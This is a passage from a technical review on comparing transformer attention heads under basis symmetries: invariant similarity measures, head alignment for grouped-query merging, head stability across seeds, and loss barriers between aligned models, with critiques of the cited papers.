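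Let C = W_K^1 (W_K^2)^T, where the superscripts number the heads. If d_h is even, rotating or reflecting head 2 can change the sum of the products of matching entries in W_K^1 and W_K^2 to any value between plus and minus the sum of C's singular values. This sum of products averages zero over random rotations.

A low raw cosine is not evidence that two heads differ. In *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-2-7B on 262,144 tokens of web text and compared the keys and values that different heads in a layer computed for the same token. Most pairs were almost perpendicular. But two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value, so heads with unrelated bases would give this result even if they had the same function. Rotating the heads to align them raised the cosines substantially.

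### What two heads share

All the heads in a layer read the same normalized residual vector. A given entry of W_QK therefore multiplies the same two residual coordinates in every head of the layer, so we can compare the heads' W_QK matrices entry by entry. We can also compare the subspaces of the residual stream that the heads read from and write to.

To compare heads in different layers, we have to assume that a direction in the residual stream has the same meaning in both layers. This is plausible because what an early head writes stays in the stream by default, but later layers can cancel it or reuse its direction for something else. Each layer's normalization also has its own learned gains, which we should multiply into the query, key and value weights before the comparison.

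### Three basis-invariant measures

The first measure is the cosine similarity of the products instead of the factors. If A and B are the query-key products of two heads, their normalized Frobenius inner product is

    s = tr(A^T B) / (|A| |B|)

where |A| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose the query token's vector and the source token's vector were independent, with mean zero and equal variance in every direction. Then s would be the correlation between the two heads' scores. Real residual vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so the correlation on actual text can be quite different.

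This measure leaves out what the heads write. It also leaves out the overall size of the scores, although doubling a head's scores sharpens its attention. But it includes any part of the score that is the same for every source token, which the softmax cancels. In a RoPE model, it compares the heads only at offset zero.

The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, measures how strongly one head's output can feed into a later head. For the later head's keys it is

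    |W_QK^2 W_OV^1| / (|W_QK^2| |W_OV^1|)

To measure how head 1's output feeds into head 2's queries, the score uses the transpose of W_QK^2 instead of W_QK^2. For head 2's values, it uses W_OV^2. The score lies between 0 and 1. Its square is an average of the squared cosines between the singular directions that head 1 writes and those that head 2 reads, weighted according to the squared singular values. Unrelated directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would give a score of about 0.036, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected for random matrices.

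A high composition score doesn't mean that the second head uses the first head's output on real text. The score doesn't account for attention patterns, so the second head might never attend to the positions where the first one writes something useful. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers between the two heads, and it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the first head increases or reduces the second head's attention to a token.

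The projection kernel compares subspaces. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to d_h. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines of these angles:

    PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i = tr(P P')
    P = W_K^T (W_K W_K^T)^-1 W_K

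Here P projects onto the subspace from which one head reads its keys, and P' projects onto the other subspace. Replacing W_K by M W_K leaves P unchanged for every invertible M. The result runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to d_h for identical ones.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* derives the kernel value expected by chance, which for two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's residual stream is about 64²/768 = 5.33, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. The kernel doesn't use singular values, so a direction that barely affects a head's scores counts as much as its strongest one. It also doesn't account for which query directions are paired with which key directions.

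### Heads on which the measures disagree

Take three heads with two internal dimensions in a residual stream with four. Let e_1 to e_4 be the residual coordinate directions, and let the heads have the products

    head A:  3 e_1 e_1^T + e_2 e_2^T
    head B:  3 e_1 e_2^T + e_2 e_1^T
    head C:  3 e_1 e_1^T + e_3 e_3^T

| Pair | Frobenius similarity | PK, query subspaces | PK, key subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
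| A and B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Heads A and B read the same subspaces, so the projection kernel has its maximum value of 2. But a token with feature e_1 attends to other tokens with e_1 in head A, and to tokens with e_2 in head B. The two products have no nonzero entries in the same position, so their Frobenius similarity is 0.

Heads A and C share their strong term, which contributes 9 of the 10 units of squared norm in each head, so their Frobenius similarity is 0.9. The kernel gives the weak terms the same weight as the strong one, and its value is 1, which is only the average for two random planes in four dimensions. Frobenius similarity is the better measure of whether two heads would score the same tokens alike, while the kernel is the better measure of whether they have access to the same information.

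### The projection kernel on GPT-2's known circuit

The main test of the projection kernel uses the heads in GPT-2 small that matter for the indirect object task. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* labels 36 of the model's 144 heads. It takes 24 labels from the original study of the task's circuit and adds 12 for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, which it identifies by their attention to repeated random tokens.

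The test scores all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by the overlap between what the first writes and what the second reads. It then checks whether the highest-scoring pairs contain labelled heads. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.25 if the pairs were ordered randomly, since a quarter of the heads have labels. The last two rows are general measures of similarity between matrices.

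| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The projection kernel does best for queries and keys, but both general measures beat it for values. On average, the composition score is barely better than chance. The kernel also averaged higher than the composition score in two other small models, with 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

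Some of the highest-scoring pairs match known connections. Head 8.10, which helps the model avoid the repeated name, scores high with the queries of name mover 9.6, and previous-token heads such as 4.11 score high with the keys of induction heads. But even the 30 highest-scoring pairs for each type of connection don't include the known links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the heads that suppress the repeated name.

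The test counts every unlabelled head as a mistake, although such a head may belong to a circuit for another task. It also doesn't control for layer. The composition score often selects heads in early layers, while the name movers and related heads are in late ones, so part of the kernel's advantage could come from selecting heads at the right depth. Comparing only pairs from the same two layers would show how much of the advantage is due to depth.

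Head 4.7, which the original circuit study had not labelled, also stood out under the kernel. Its output overlaps strongly with what many later heads read, and its input overlaps with what many earlier heads write. The paper found that the head attends from each token to that same token, and calls it an identity head. But on the test sequences, only 36% of its attention followed this pattern on average, compared with 97% for head 0.3, so the label describes only part of its behavior.

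### How different are the heads in a layer?

Pairwise similarities can also show how varied a layer's heads are. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) studies an attention design that saves memory during text generation. Each head's key matrix is the sum of a matrix shared across the layer and a low-rank matrix of its own, and the value matrices have the same form. The paper uses Frobenius similarity to test whether this sharing makes the heads more alike.

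For a model with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer, they put the similarities between all pairs of heads into an 18 by 18 table. They divided the table's eigenvalues by their sum and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares. The result, called the effective rank, is 18 if no two heads are similar and 1 if all the products are the same up to scale. A second version first centers the table to remove the heads' average product.

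The table below gives both versions as percentages of 18. Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one small vector per token. The fourth column, which is not in the paper, divides the centered figure by the highest value that centering allows. That maximum is 17/18, or 94.4%, because subtracting an average removes one dimension.

| Design | Uncentered | Centered | Centered, relative to maximum | Test loss |
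|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-head | 98.9% | 94.0% | 99.5% | 2.389 |
| Low-rank key-value | 98.3% | 93.5% | 99.0% | 2.376 |
| Grouped-query | 95.4% | 91.7% | 97.1% | 2.397 |
| Multi-head latent | 92.7% | 91.6% | 97.0% | 2.392 |
| Multi-query | 86.2% | 91.0% | 96.4% | 2.408 |

The low-rank design keeps its heads almost as different as plain attention does. Relative to the maximum, centering raises the figure for every design, and most for multi-query attention. O'Neill and colleagues, however, say that centering raises the figure only for multi-query attention, and they conclude that its heads make up for their shared keys with more varied queries.

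Two heads with the same W_K but unrelated query matrices have nearly unrelated query-key products, so the similarity between the multi-query heads must come partly from something their trained queries have in common. Showing that these queries compensate for the shared keys would require comparing them with the queries of a plain model.

Even an untrained layer would score nearly 100% for diversity, because two heads with random weights would have a Frobenius similarity very close to zero. Diversity doesn't reliably predict performance either. Latent attention had less diverse heads than grouped-query attention but a lower loss. In the largest models, with 6.3 billion parameters, multi-query attention had a lower loss than plain attention.

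The models also normalize their queries and keys, so two heads with a similarity of 1 could still attend to different tokens. The reported settings are also inconsistent. The analysis gives the rank of the head-specific matrices as 64, but by the paper's formula, the stated memory use of 48.4% corresponds to a rank of about 55.

### Predicting induction heads from the weights

If an invariant captures something about a head's function, it might identify the head's type without running the model. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* tests this with a number called ρ, which measures how much a RoPE head's scores can depend on distance. With W_QK(t) as the query-key matrix at offset t, ρ is the average of

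    |W_QK(t) − W_QK(0)|² / |W_QK(0)|²

over the offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's context length. No change of basis that RoPE permits affects it.

A head that uses only one coordinate pair, with the identity matrix as both its query and key weights for that pair, has a ρ of about 2.0 for offsets up to 2,048 if the pair is the fastest-rotating one, and about 0.005 if it rotates at 0.0001 radians per token. A low ρ therefore suggests that a head relies on slow pairs, whose contribution hardly changes with distance. This would suit an induction head, which has to match an earlier token wherever it occurred.

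The paper measured how strongly each head continues repeated random sequences and compared this induction score with ρ. Induction heads had low values in all four models:

| Model | Rank correlation | Ten strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | in the lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | in the lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | in the lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | in the lowest 30% |

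The correlations are strong for a single number computed from weights, but ρ does not identify induction heads on its own. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30% by ρ contains about 300 candidates for ten induction heads. The paper says that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient, although a correlation in four models cannot show that it is necessary.

The paper doesn't control for layer, so if both ρ and induction scores vary with depth, the correlation could partly reflect a head's depth rather than its function. It tests only induction heads and doesn't compare ρ with simpler predictors, such as the share of a head's weight norm in slow pairs. A term that gives every source token the same score can also change ρ without changing attention, though the paper argues that weight decay should keep such terms small.

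A second experiment used ρ to decide which heads to modify. YaRN changes a model's RoPE frequencies so that the model can handle longer texts. Applying YaRN to all the heads of Mistral-7B raised perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 19.37 (lower is better), while applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised perplexity to 12.92. But modifying fewer heads should do less damage anyway, and the paper doesn't report the result for a random half.

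### Aligning heads before merging them

Invariants aren't enough to combine the weights of two heads, which is necessary when converting a plain model to grouped-query attention. The conversion usually starts by averaging the original key and value matrices in each group to get the shared ones. Because each head's basis is arbitrary, averaging can destroy information. For example, if two heads compute the same function but one stores its keys with the opposite sign, their key matrices average to zero.

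Jin and colleagues therefore align the heads first. Let V_1 and V_2 contain the values that two heads compute for the same tokens, with one column per token. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes the squared distance between Q V_2 and V_1. It has an exact solution:

    V_1 V_2^T = Φ Σ Ψ^T   (singular value decomposition)
    Q = Φ Ψ^T

Replacing W_V^2 with Q W_V^2 and W_O^2 with W_O^2 Q^T aligns the values without changing the model's output. The paper prints the transpose of this Q, which would rotate the values in the wrong direction.

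For a group of more than two heads, the method rotates each head towards the group's average, recomputes the average and repeats until the average settles. It then averages the aligned matrices to initialize the shared ones. During further training, a mask gradually replaces each head's original key and value matrices with the shared ones, while the model learns to match the outputs of a fine-tuned copy of the original model.

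When two Llama-2-7B heads are aligned, the values can be rotated freely in 128 dimensions, which gives 8,128 free angles. RoPE leaves the keys only 64 angles, one for each coordinate pair, and each pair must be matched with the pair of the same frequency in the other head. For one pair, let k_1 and k_2 be the two heads' keys within that pair, and let C be the 2 by 2 matrix that sums k_1 k_2^T over the tokens. The angle that best rotates k_2 onto k_1 is the direction of the point (C_11 + C_22, C_21 − C_12), measured from the horizontal axis. RoPE also permits rescaling each pair, but Jin and colleagues don't do this.

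The next table gives average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tasks, with and without alignment. The aligned version minimizes the distance between the heads' keys and values. Both versions merge adjacent heads and have the same training budget, so the difference in accuracy is due to alignment.

| Model and number of key-value heads | Without alignment | With alignment | Gain (points) |
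|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 32 to 16 | 84.60% | 86.16% | 1.56 |
| Llama-2-7B, 32 to 8 | 81.65% | 84.54% | 2.89 |
| Llama-2-7B, 32 to 4 | 77.03% | 81.77% | 4.74 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, 16 to 8 | 64.99% | 68.54% | 3.55 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, 16 to 4 | 59.55% | 65.33% | 5.78 |

Alignment helps in every row, and it helps more when more heads have to share. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance. The first aligned model also outperforms the fine-tuned original, which reached 85.48%. But the merged model trained for five passes over the task data and the original for only two, so this doesn't show that merging improves a model.

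Jin and colleagues also used similarity after alignment to choose which heads to merge, searching for groups with high total similarity between either the keys or the values. This raised average accuracy by at most 0.6 points over merging adjacent heads under the same alignment criterion, and in one case lowered it by 3.7 points. Similar keys or values may be a poor guide to which heads to merge because comparing them ignores the queries that use the keys and the output matrices that use the values.

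## How can heads be compared across separately trained models?

Two heads in the same layer read the same residual vectors, so comparing them only requires accounting for their head bases. Models that start from different random weights each have their own residual stream, with its own coordinates. The products W_QK and W_OV depend on those coordinates, even though they don't depend on the head basis.

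### The second unknown

Let T be an orthogonal d by d matrix, and suppose the second model stores T x wherever the first stores x. To compute the same function, its heads need the products

    W_QK' = T W_QK T^T
    W_OV' = T W_OV T^T

In the score (T x_i)^T (T W_QK T^T) (T x_j), T cancels and leaves x_i^T W_QK x_j. The head's output becomes T W_OV x_j, which is the old output in the new coordinates.

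A small example shows what this does to a direct comparison. Take a residual stream with two dimensions and heads with one. The head in model A has W_QK = e_1 e_1^T, the head in model B has W_QK = e_2 e_2^T, and T swaps the two coordinates. The Frobenius similarity of the products is zero, because they have no nonzero entry in the same position. Now give both models the same three tokens:

| | Query token | Source a | Source b | Scores of a and b |
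|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (-1, 3) | 3 and -3 |
| Model B | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, -1) | 3 and -3 |

The two heads attend identically on every text.

T has to be orthogonal because of normalization. RMSNorm, a common type, divides each vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotations and reflections preserve but stretches don't. The learned gains can again go into the weights that follow, and GPT-2's LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm if one removes the mean from everything the model writes to the residual stream.

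Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, include one more freedom, the scale of the residual stream. Multiplying the whole stream by a positive number g doesn't change the model's output, because the next normalization layer divides g out. W_QK stays the same, but W_OV becomes g times as large, so even the size of W_OV isn't directly comparable between models.

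Some quantities, such as the singular values of W_QK, don't depend on T. Neither does the similarity of two heads within one model, since T cancels from tr(A^T B) when it acts on both products. One could therefore compare two models' tables of head-to-head similarities without knowing T. Comparing these quantities can show that two heads differ but not that they match, since many different heads have the same singular values.

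### Comparing attention patterns

The simplest way to avoid T is to run both models on the same text and compare where their heads attend. An attention weight is defined for a pair of tokens and involves no residual coordinates. If the models split text into the same tokens, their attention matrices have the same size even if their widths differ.

This comparison ignores W_OV, so two heads that both attend to the previous token count as the same even if one copies the token's identity and the other writes its part of speech. Differences in earlier layers can also cause a mismatch, because they change the input to later heads.

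Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) applied this method on a large scale in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 24 small GPT-style architectures from 50 random seeds each. The architectures differed in number of layers (two, four or eight), heads per layer (8 or 16), whether they had feed-forward layers, and optimizer (Adam or AdamW). The researchers also trained GPT-2 small from five seeds with each optimizer, which brought the total to 26 architectures.

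For each head, they flattened its attention matrix on a prompt into a vector and computed the cosine similarity with every head in the same layer of another seed. They averaged each pair's similarity over 100 prompts and kept the highest average from each seed. A head's stability is the mean of these values over all the other seeds.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly. The best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, although matches for middle-layer heads were often in neighboring layers.

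**What counts as a low score?** The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because even very different heads can have a high cosine. Compare a head that attends only to the current token with one that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. On a text of n tokens, the cosine between their attention matrices is

    √( (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) / n )

This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues find that stability falls sharply as prompts lengthen from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but at least part of the drop follows from simple arithmetic.

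The high scores in early layers have a similar problem. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within each model and found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbors, while middle-layer heads are the most distinct. If all the heads in a layer have similar patterns, each of them will have a good match in another seed. Several heads can also share the same best match, because the method doesn't pair them one to one. A head's best-match score in another seed would be more informative if it were reported with its best-match score among the other heads in its own layer.

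AdamW, which adds weight decay, made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only ones, with little change in perplexity. Layers with larger query weights were less stable. Bali and colleagues conclude that keeping weights small makes heads more reproducible. This may be right, but smaller weights also lower the scores and flatten the attention patterns, and flat patterns resemble one another even when the heads do different things. The norm of W_Q also depends on the head basis, so the norm of W_QK would be a better measure of how sharply a head can attend.

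The residual stream scored much higher for stability across seeds than the heads did, but the scores are on different scales, so the gap doesn't show that the residual stream is more reproducible. The researchers compared heads by the cosine of their attention matrices, and the residual stream by centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how similar the vectors are to one another within each model, so an unknown rotation or overall scale has no effect.

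### Do circuits recur?

Researchers usually describe a circuit by naming heads in one trained model. The stability results suggest that a middle-layer head often has no close counterpart in the same layer of another seed, at least in models with up to 124 million parameters. Unstable heads may still be important. When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, the less stable heads in later layers tended to matter more, though the correlations were small and noisy.

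If a head has only a poor match in a second model, that model may still perform the same function but divide it among its heads differently, as the hypothesis of attention superposition would predict. The claim that "this head recurs" is therefore much stronger than "some set of heads performs this function in every model".

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested the weaker kind of claim for attention to the previous token. He used Pythia language models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size and 16 training checkpoints from each model. At every checkpoint, he recorded the largest average share of attention that any head gave to the previous token.

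Heads of this kind emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across the models. Larger models developed the behavior somewhat earlier and more strongly. The positions of these heads varied considerably more than when they emerged.

Trott distinguishes five ways components of two models can correspond: by function, by position, by when they develop, by their relations to other components, and by their location in weight space. He notes that an attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient to establish a head's function. Location in weight space is the hardest to use, because both T and the head bases can change a head's weights without changing what the head does.

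### Products in a shared vocabulary

If two models use the same vocabulary, its tokens can replace the residual coordinates. Let E be the d by V matrix of token embeddings, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and let U be the V by d matrix that turns the final residual vector into output scores. Each head then has two V by V tables:

    E^T W_QK E    how strongly each query token matches each source token
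    U W_OV E      how attending to each source token changes each output score

A change of residual coordinates turns E into T E and U into U T^T, so T cancels from both tables. Elhage and colleagues used such tables to interpret small attention-only models. Before using the tables, one should normalize each embedding as the model does and multiply the normalization gains into the weights.

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but one doesn't need to compute them all. If A and B are the query-key products of two heads and C = E_A E_B^T, the sum of the products of matching table entries is

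    tr(A^T C B C^T)

C has a row for each residual dimension of the first model and a column for each of the second, so the comparison also works between models of different widths. It covers W_OV as well as W_QK, unlike a comparison of attention patterns. It weights rare and common tokens equally, although one could weight the columns of E by frequency.

The tables cover only the direct path, on which a head reads the original embeddings and its output goes straight to the final scores. They can therefore miss a head's main function. An induction head, for example, matches the current token with information that an earlier head has copied from the token before each source. That information is in a different subspace from the source token's own embedding, so the match need not appear in E^T W_QK E. The table also omits the matching of position vectors that a GPT-2 head uses to find the previous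 token. Two such heads could have unrelated tables and still do the same job, and two heads with similar tables could read quite different information from the earlier layers.

### Estimating the alignment

Comparing whole products requires estimating T. Theus and colleagues estimate it by collecting the weights that read from or write to the residual stream in each model, then finding the orthogonal matrix that brings the two collections closest together. This is the same Procrustes problem as aligning two heads, but in d dimensions instead of d_h.

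They then order the heads. For every pair of heads in a layer, they add the squared differences between the aligned query-key products and between the aligned value-output products, and choose the pairing with the smallest total. They order the feed-forward neurons in a similar way. The best T and the best ordering depend on each other, so they repeat the steps. In their small vision models, five rounds were enough.

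The head bases are still unknown at this point. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, align them with one rotation for each head's queries and keys and another for its values and outputs. For the queries and keys, this is again a Procrustes problem. With superscripts for the models, the matrix to decompose is

    W_Q^A (W_Q^B)^T + W_K^A (W_K^B)^T = Φ Σ Ψ^T

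The rotation Φ Ψ^T then multiplies both W_Q^B and W_K^B. Zhang and colleagues also reorder feed-forward neurons, but they leave the residual coordinates and the head order fixed. Their method therefore suits models that already share both, such as two that began from the same pretrained weights. Zhang and colleagues report that the matching improves merged models on language and vision tasks.

Tran and colleagues use gradient descent to search over all invertible matrices, starting from the best rotation. With RoPE, the query-key problem splits into separate problems for each coordinate pair, each of which a one-dimensional search can solve.

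**What misaligned head bases cost.** Suppose two models are identical except that a rotation R separates their query-key bases. Averaging their stored factors gives the query-key product

    W_Q^T [ (2I + R + R^T) / 4 ] W_K

If the bases agree, the matrix in brackets is the identity. If they differ by a 90-degree rotation in every plane, it is half the identity, which halves every score and flattens the attention. If they differ by a random rotation, it is half the identity on average. The same thing happens to the output if the value bases disagree.

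### Why an average of two heads may not be a head

Averaging the products instead of the factors avoids the head bases, but the result usually doesn't fit in one head. A head with d_h internal dimensions can only store a product of rank d_h or less, and the average of two products can have rank up to 2d_h. In GPT-2, each product has rank 64. Two 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space generally share only the zero vector, so the average usually has rank 128.

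Suppose two heads with one internal dimension have the products e_1 e_1^T and e_2 e_2^T, and this time their residual coordinates already agree, so the heads really are different. The options are:

| Way of combining the heads | Resulting W_QK | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average the products | (0.5, 0; 0, 0.5) | 2 |
| Average the factors | (0.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25) | 1 |
| Keep one term of the averaged product | (0.5, 0; 0, 0) | 1 |

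After averaging the factors, a token with feature e_1 gives a score of 0.25 to tokens with e_1 and to tokens with e_2, though neither original head gives positive scores to both. Keeping only one term of the averaged product deletes the other head's function. Both results have the smallest squared error a rank-one approximation of the averaged product can have, so a better compression method wouldn't help.

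Stacking the two query matrices and the two key matrices, and dividing each stack by √2, gives a head with 2d_h internal dimensions whose query-key product is exactly the average of the original two. This doubles the size of the keys the model stores while generating text. If the two heads agree after alignment, they use the same subspaces, so the average has rank d_h and fits in a head of the original width.

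The distinction affects how we read the results of Theus and colleagues. They define the merged model as an average of parameters, but don't specify whether those parameters are the factors or the products. Averaging the products could require heads with twice as many internal dimensions as the originals. Tran and colleagues say the method does not use the symmetries inside each head, as do Li and Shen.

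### How far the loss barrier falls

To test an alignment, researchers measure the loss along a straight line from one model's weights to the other's. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the average loss of the two original models. Some papers weight that average by the position along the line. If the barrier is near zero, the models are linearly mode connected, and averaging their weights does little harm.

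The cleanest evidence about head bases comes from an experiment in which T is known. Tran and colleagues took small image and text classifiers, reset only the first attention layer, and retrained it several times with everything else frozen. All the retrained layers therefore had to use the same residual coordinates, and only the head order and head bases could differ. Across four datasets, with position vectors or RoPE, the loss barrier as a share of its unaligned value was:

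| What the method aligned | Remaining loss barrier |
|---|---|
| Head order only | 62% to 91% |
| Head order and rotations of the head bases | 10% to 16% |
| Head order and all permitted changes of head basis | 7% to 11% |

Putting the heads in the right order helps only a little if their bases still differ. Most of the improvement comes from rotations, and a smaller part comes from stretches.

Comparing whole models that were trained separately also requires an estimate of T. The next table gives barriers in nats for the best method in each paper. Both methods align the residual stream, the head order and the feed-forward neurons, but only Li and Shen also align the head bases. ViT is a transformer for images.

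| Source | Models | Barrier before | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theus and colleagues | Small ViT, CIFAR-10 images | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Theus and colleagues | Six-layer GPT-2, books | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| Li and Shen | ViT-Base, ImageNet | 6.57 | 0.82 |
| Li and Shen | Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Li and Shen | Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Li and Shen | Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| Li and Shen | OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

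Matching the weights alone didn't achieve these results. It lowered the barrier from 1.69 to 0.36 in the small ViTs but raised it from 4.99 to 5.65 in Pythia-410M. The methods in the table therefore go on to train the alignment. They repeatedly average the two models, compute the averaged model's loss on data, and adjust the alignment to reduce that loss. The alignment can use only permitted changes of coordinates, so each original model still computes the same function.

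Theus and colleagues found that this training hardly changed the ordering of heads and neurons and mostly made small corrections to T. When the residual stream's coordinates could only be reordered, a barrier of 0.45 remained in the small ViTs and 1.58 in GPT-2, so rotations were necessary.

Li and Shen found that leaving out the head bases raised the barrier from 0.82 to 1.48 in ViT-Base and from 0.18 to 0.37 in Pythia-160M. The value-output bases accounted for more of this increase than the query-key bases, which made no measurable difference in Pythia-160M.

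The low barriers for the merged large language models probably overstate how compatible the original models are. Li and Shen trained the alignments on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on its test set, whereas the original models had trained on much broader data. For Pythia-1B, the residual rotation and the value bases alone provide about 10.5 million adjustable directions. With that many, training the alignment could adapt the averaged model to Wikipedia.

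The perplexities along the line suggest that this happened. The two Pythia-1B models each have a perplexity of about 17.7. A mixture with 10% of one model has a perplexity of 12.99, much better than either, and the halfway point has 22.25. The loss at the halfway point is 0.23 nats higher than that of the original models and 0.54 nats higher than that of the 10% mixture.

Results on other tasks are considerably weaker. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scores 83.9%, the aligned average 64.4%, and the unaligned average 35.5%. On the easier part of the ARC science benchmark, the scores are 56.7%, 37.2% and 29.1%. Alignment helps on both, but the aligned average is still well below the original model. Li and Shen acknowledge this and suggest training the alignment on more data.

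This problem is less serious for Theus and colleagues' small models, because they trained the alignment on the same data as the models. The zero barrier for their ViTs is therefore better evidence that separately trained models can be nearly equivalent, although these models are small and the task is easy.

### Failed alignment or a real difference?

A high barrier can mean that the models compute different things, or that the search missed the right alignment. When Tran and colleagues retrained entire models, they found linear connectivity on small datasets but not on ImageNet or three larger text datasets, even after trying many head orders and seeds. But their method, as they describe it, aligns attention heads and feed-forward neurons without rotating the residual stream. Theus and colleagues and Li and Shen did rotate it, and the barriers they obtained make it plausible that Tran and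 colleagues' search missed the right alignment.

Tran and colleagues warn against concluding that no low-loss line exists. Nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, and there is no general way to prove that an alignment is the best one.

In some cases, we can tell that a poor alignment caused the barrier. Theus and colleagues trained the alignment of the same ViTs from two starting points. The barrier vanished within one or two passes over the data when training started from the weight-matching solution, but was still positive after 15 passes when it started with no prior matching. The models were the same both times, so the remaining barrier came from the search for an alignment.

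Li and Shen compared transforming one model with transforming both, and proved that the two methods can reach the same set of merged functions. Transforming both instead of one still lowered the barrier from 1.05 to 0.82 in ViT-Base and from 0.27 to 0.18 in Pythia-160M. That improvement can only come from an easier search, and the remaining barriers may also be partly due to the search.

The paired models also differ in ways that no alignment should remove. One Pythia model in each pair was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, and the two 1.8B models were trained on different datasets. The barrier of 1.53 for OLMo-7B could come from the training data, the optimizer's path or an incomplete search, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

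A real difference between two heads is easier to establish with quantities that don't depend on the alignment. If A and B are their query-key products, with singular values σ_k(A) and σ_k(B) in decreasing order, then for every orthogonal T

    |A − T B T^T| ≥ √( Σ_k (σ_k(A) − σ_k(B))² )

Heads with singular values (3, 1) and (2, 2) therefore stay at least 1.41 apart however well we align the models. The difference might still have no effect on real text if the residual vectors rarely point in the directions where the heads differ.

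A researcher should also test the alignment method on a case with a known answer. One can rotate a single model's residual stream, shuffle its heads and change their bases, then check whether the method can undo these changes. If it can't, we can't infer anything about separately trained models from its failure to align them. Singh's twins, which started training from equivalent weights, are a harder test, because training can add real differences to the known change of basis.

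The most direct test of a matched pair would be to transplant the head from model B into model A. This involves writing B's head in A's coordinates, as T^T W_QK T and T^T W_OV T, adjusting the scale of its output, and substituting it for the matching head in A. The transplanted head receives A's residual vectors, so differences in earlier layers can't affect the comparison. If the heads match, the loss should rise much less than it does after removing A's head or replacing it with an unmatched one. T is the same for every head, so a badly estimated T should spoil most of the transplants, while a real difference should spoil only those of the heads that differ.
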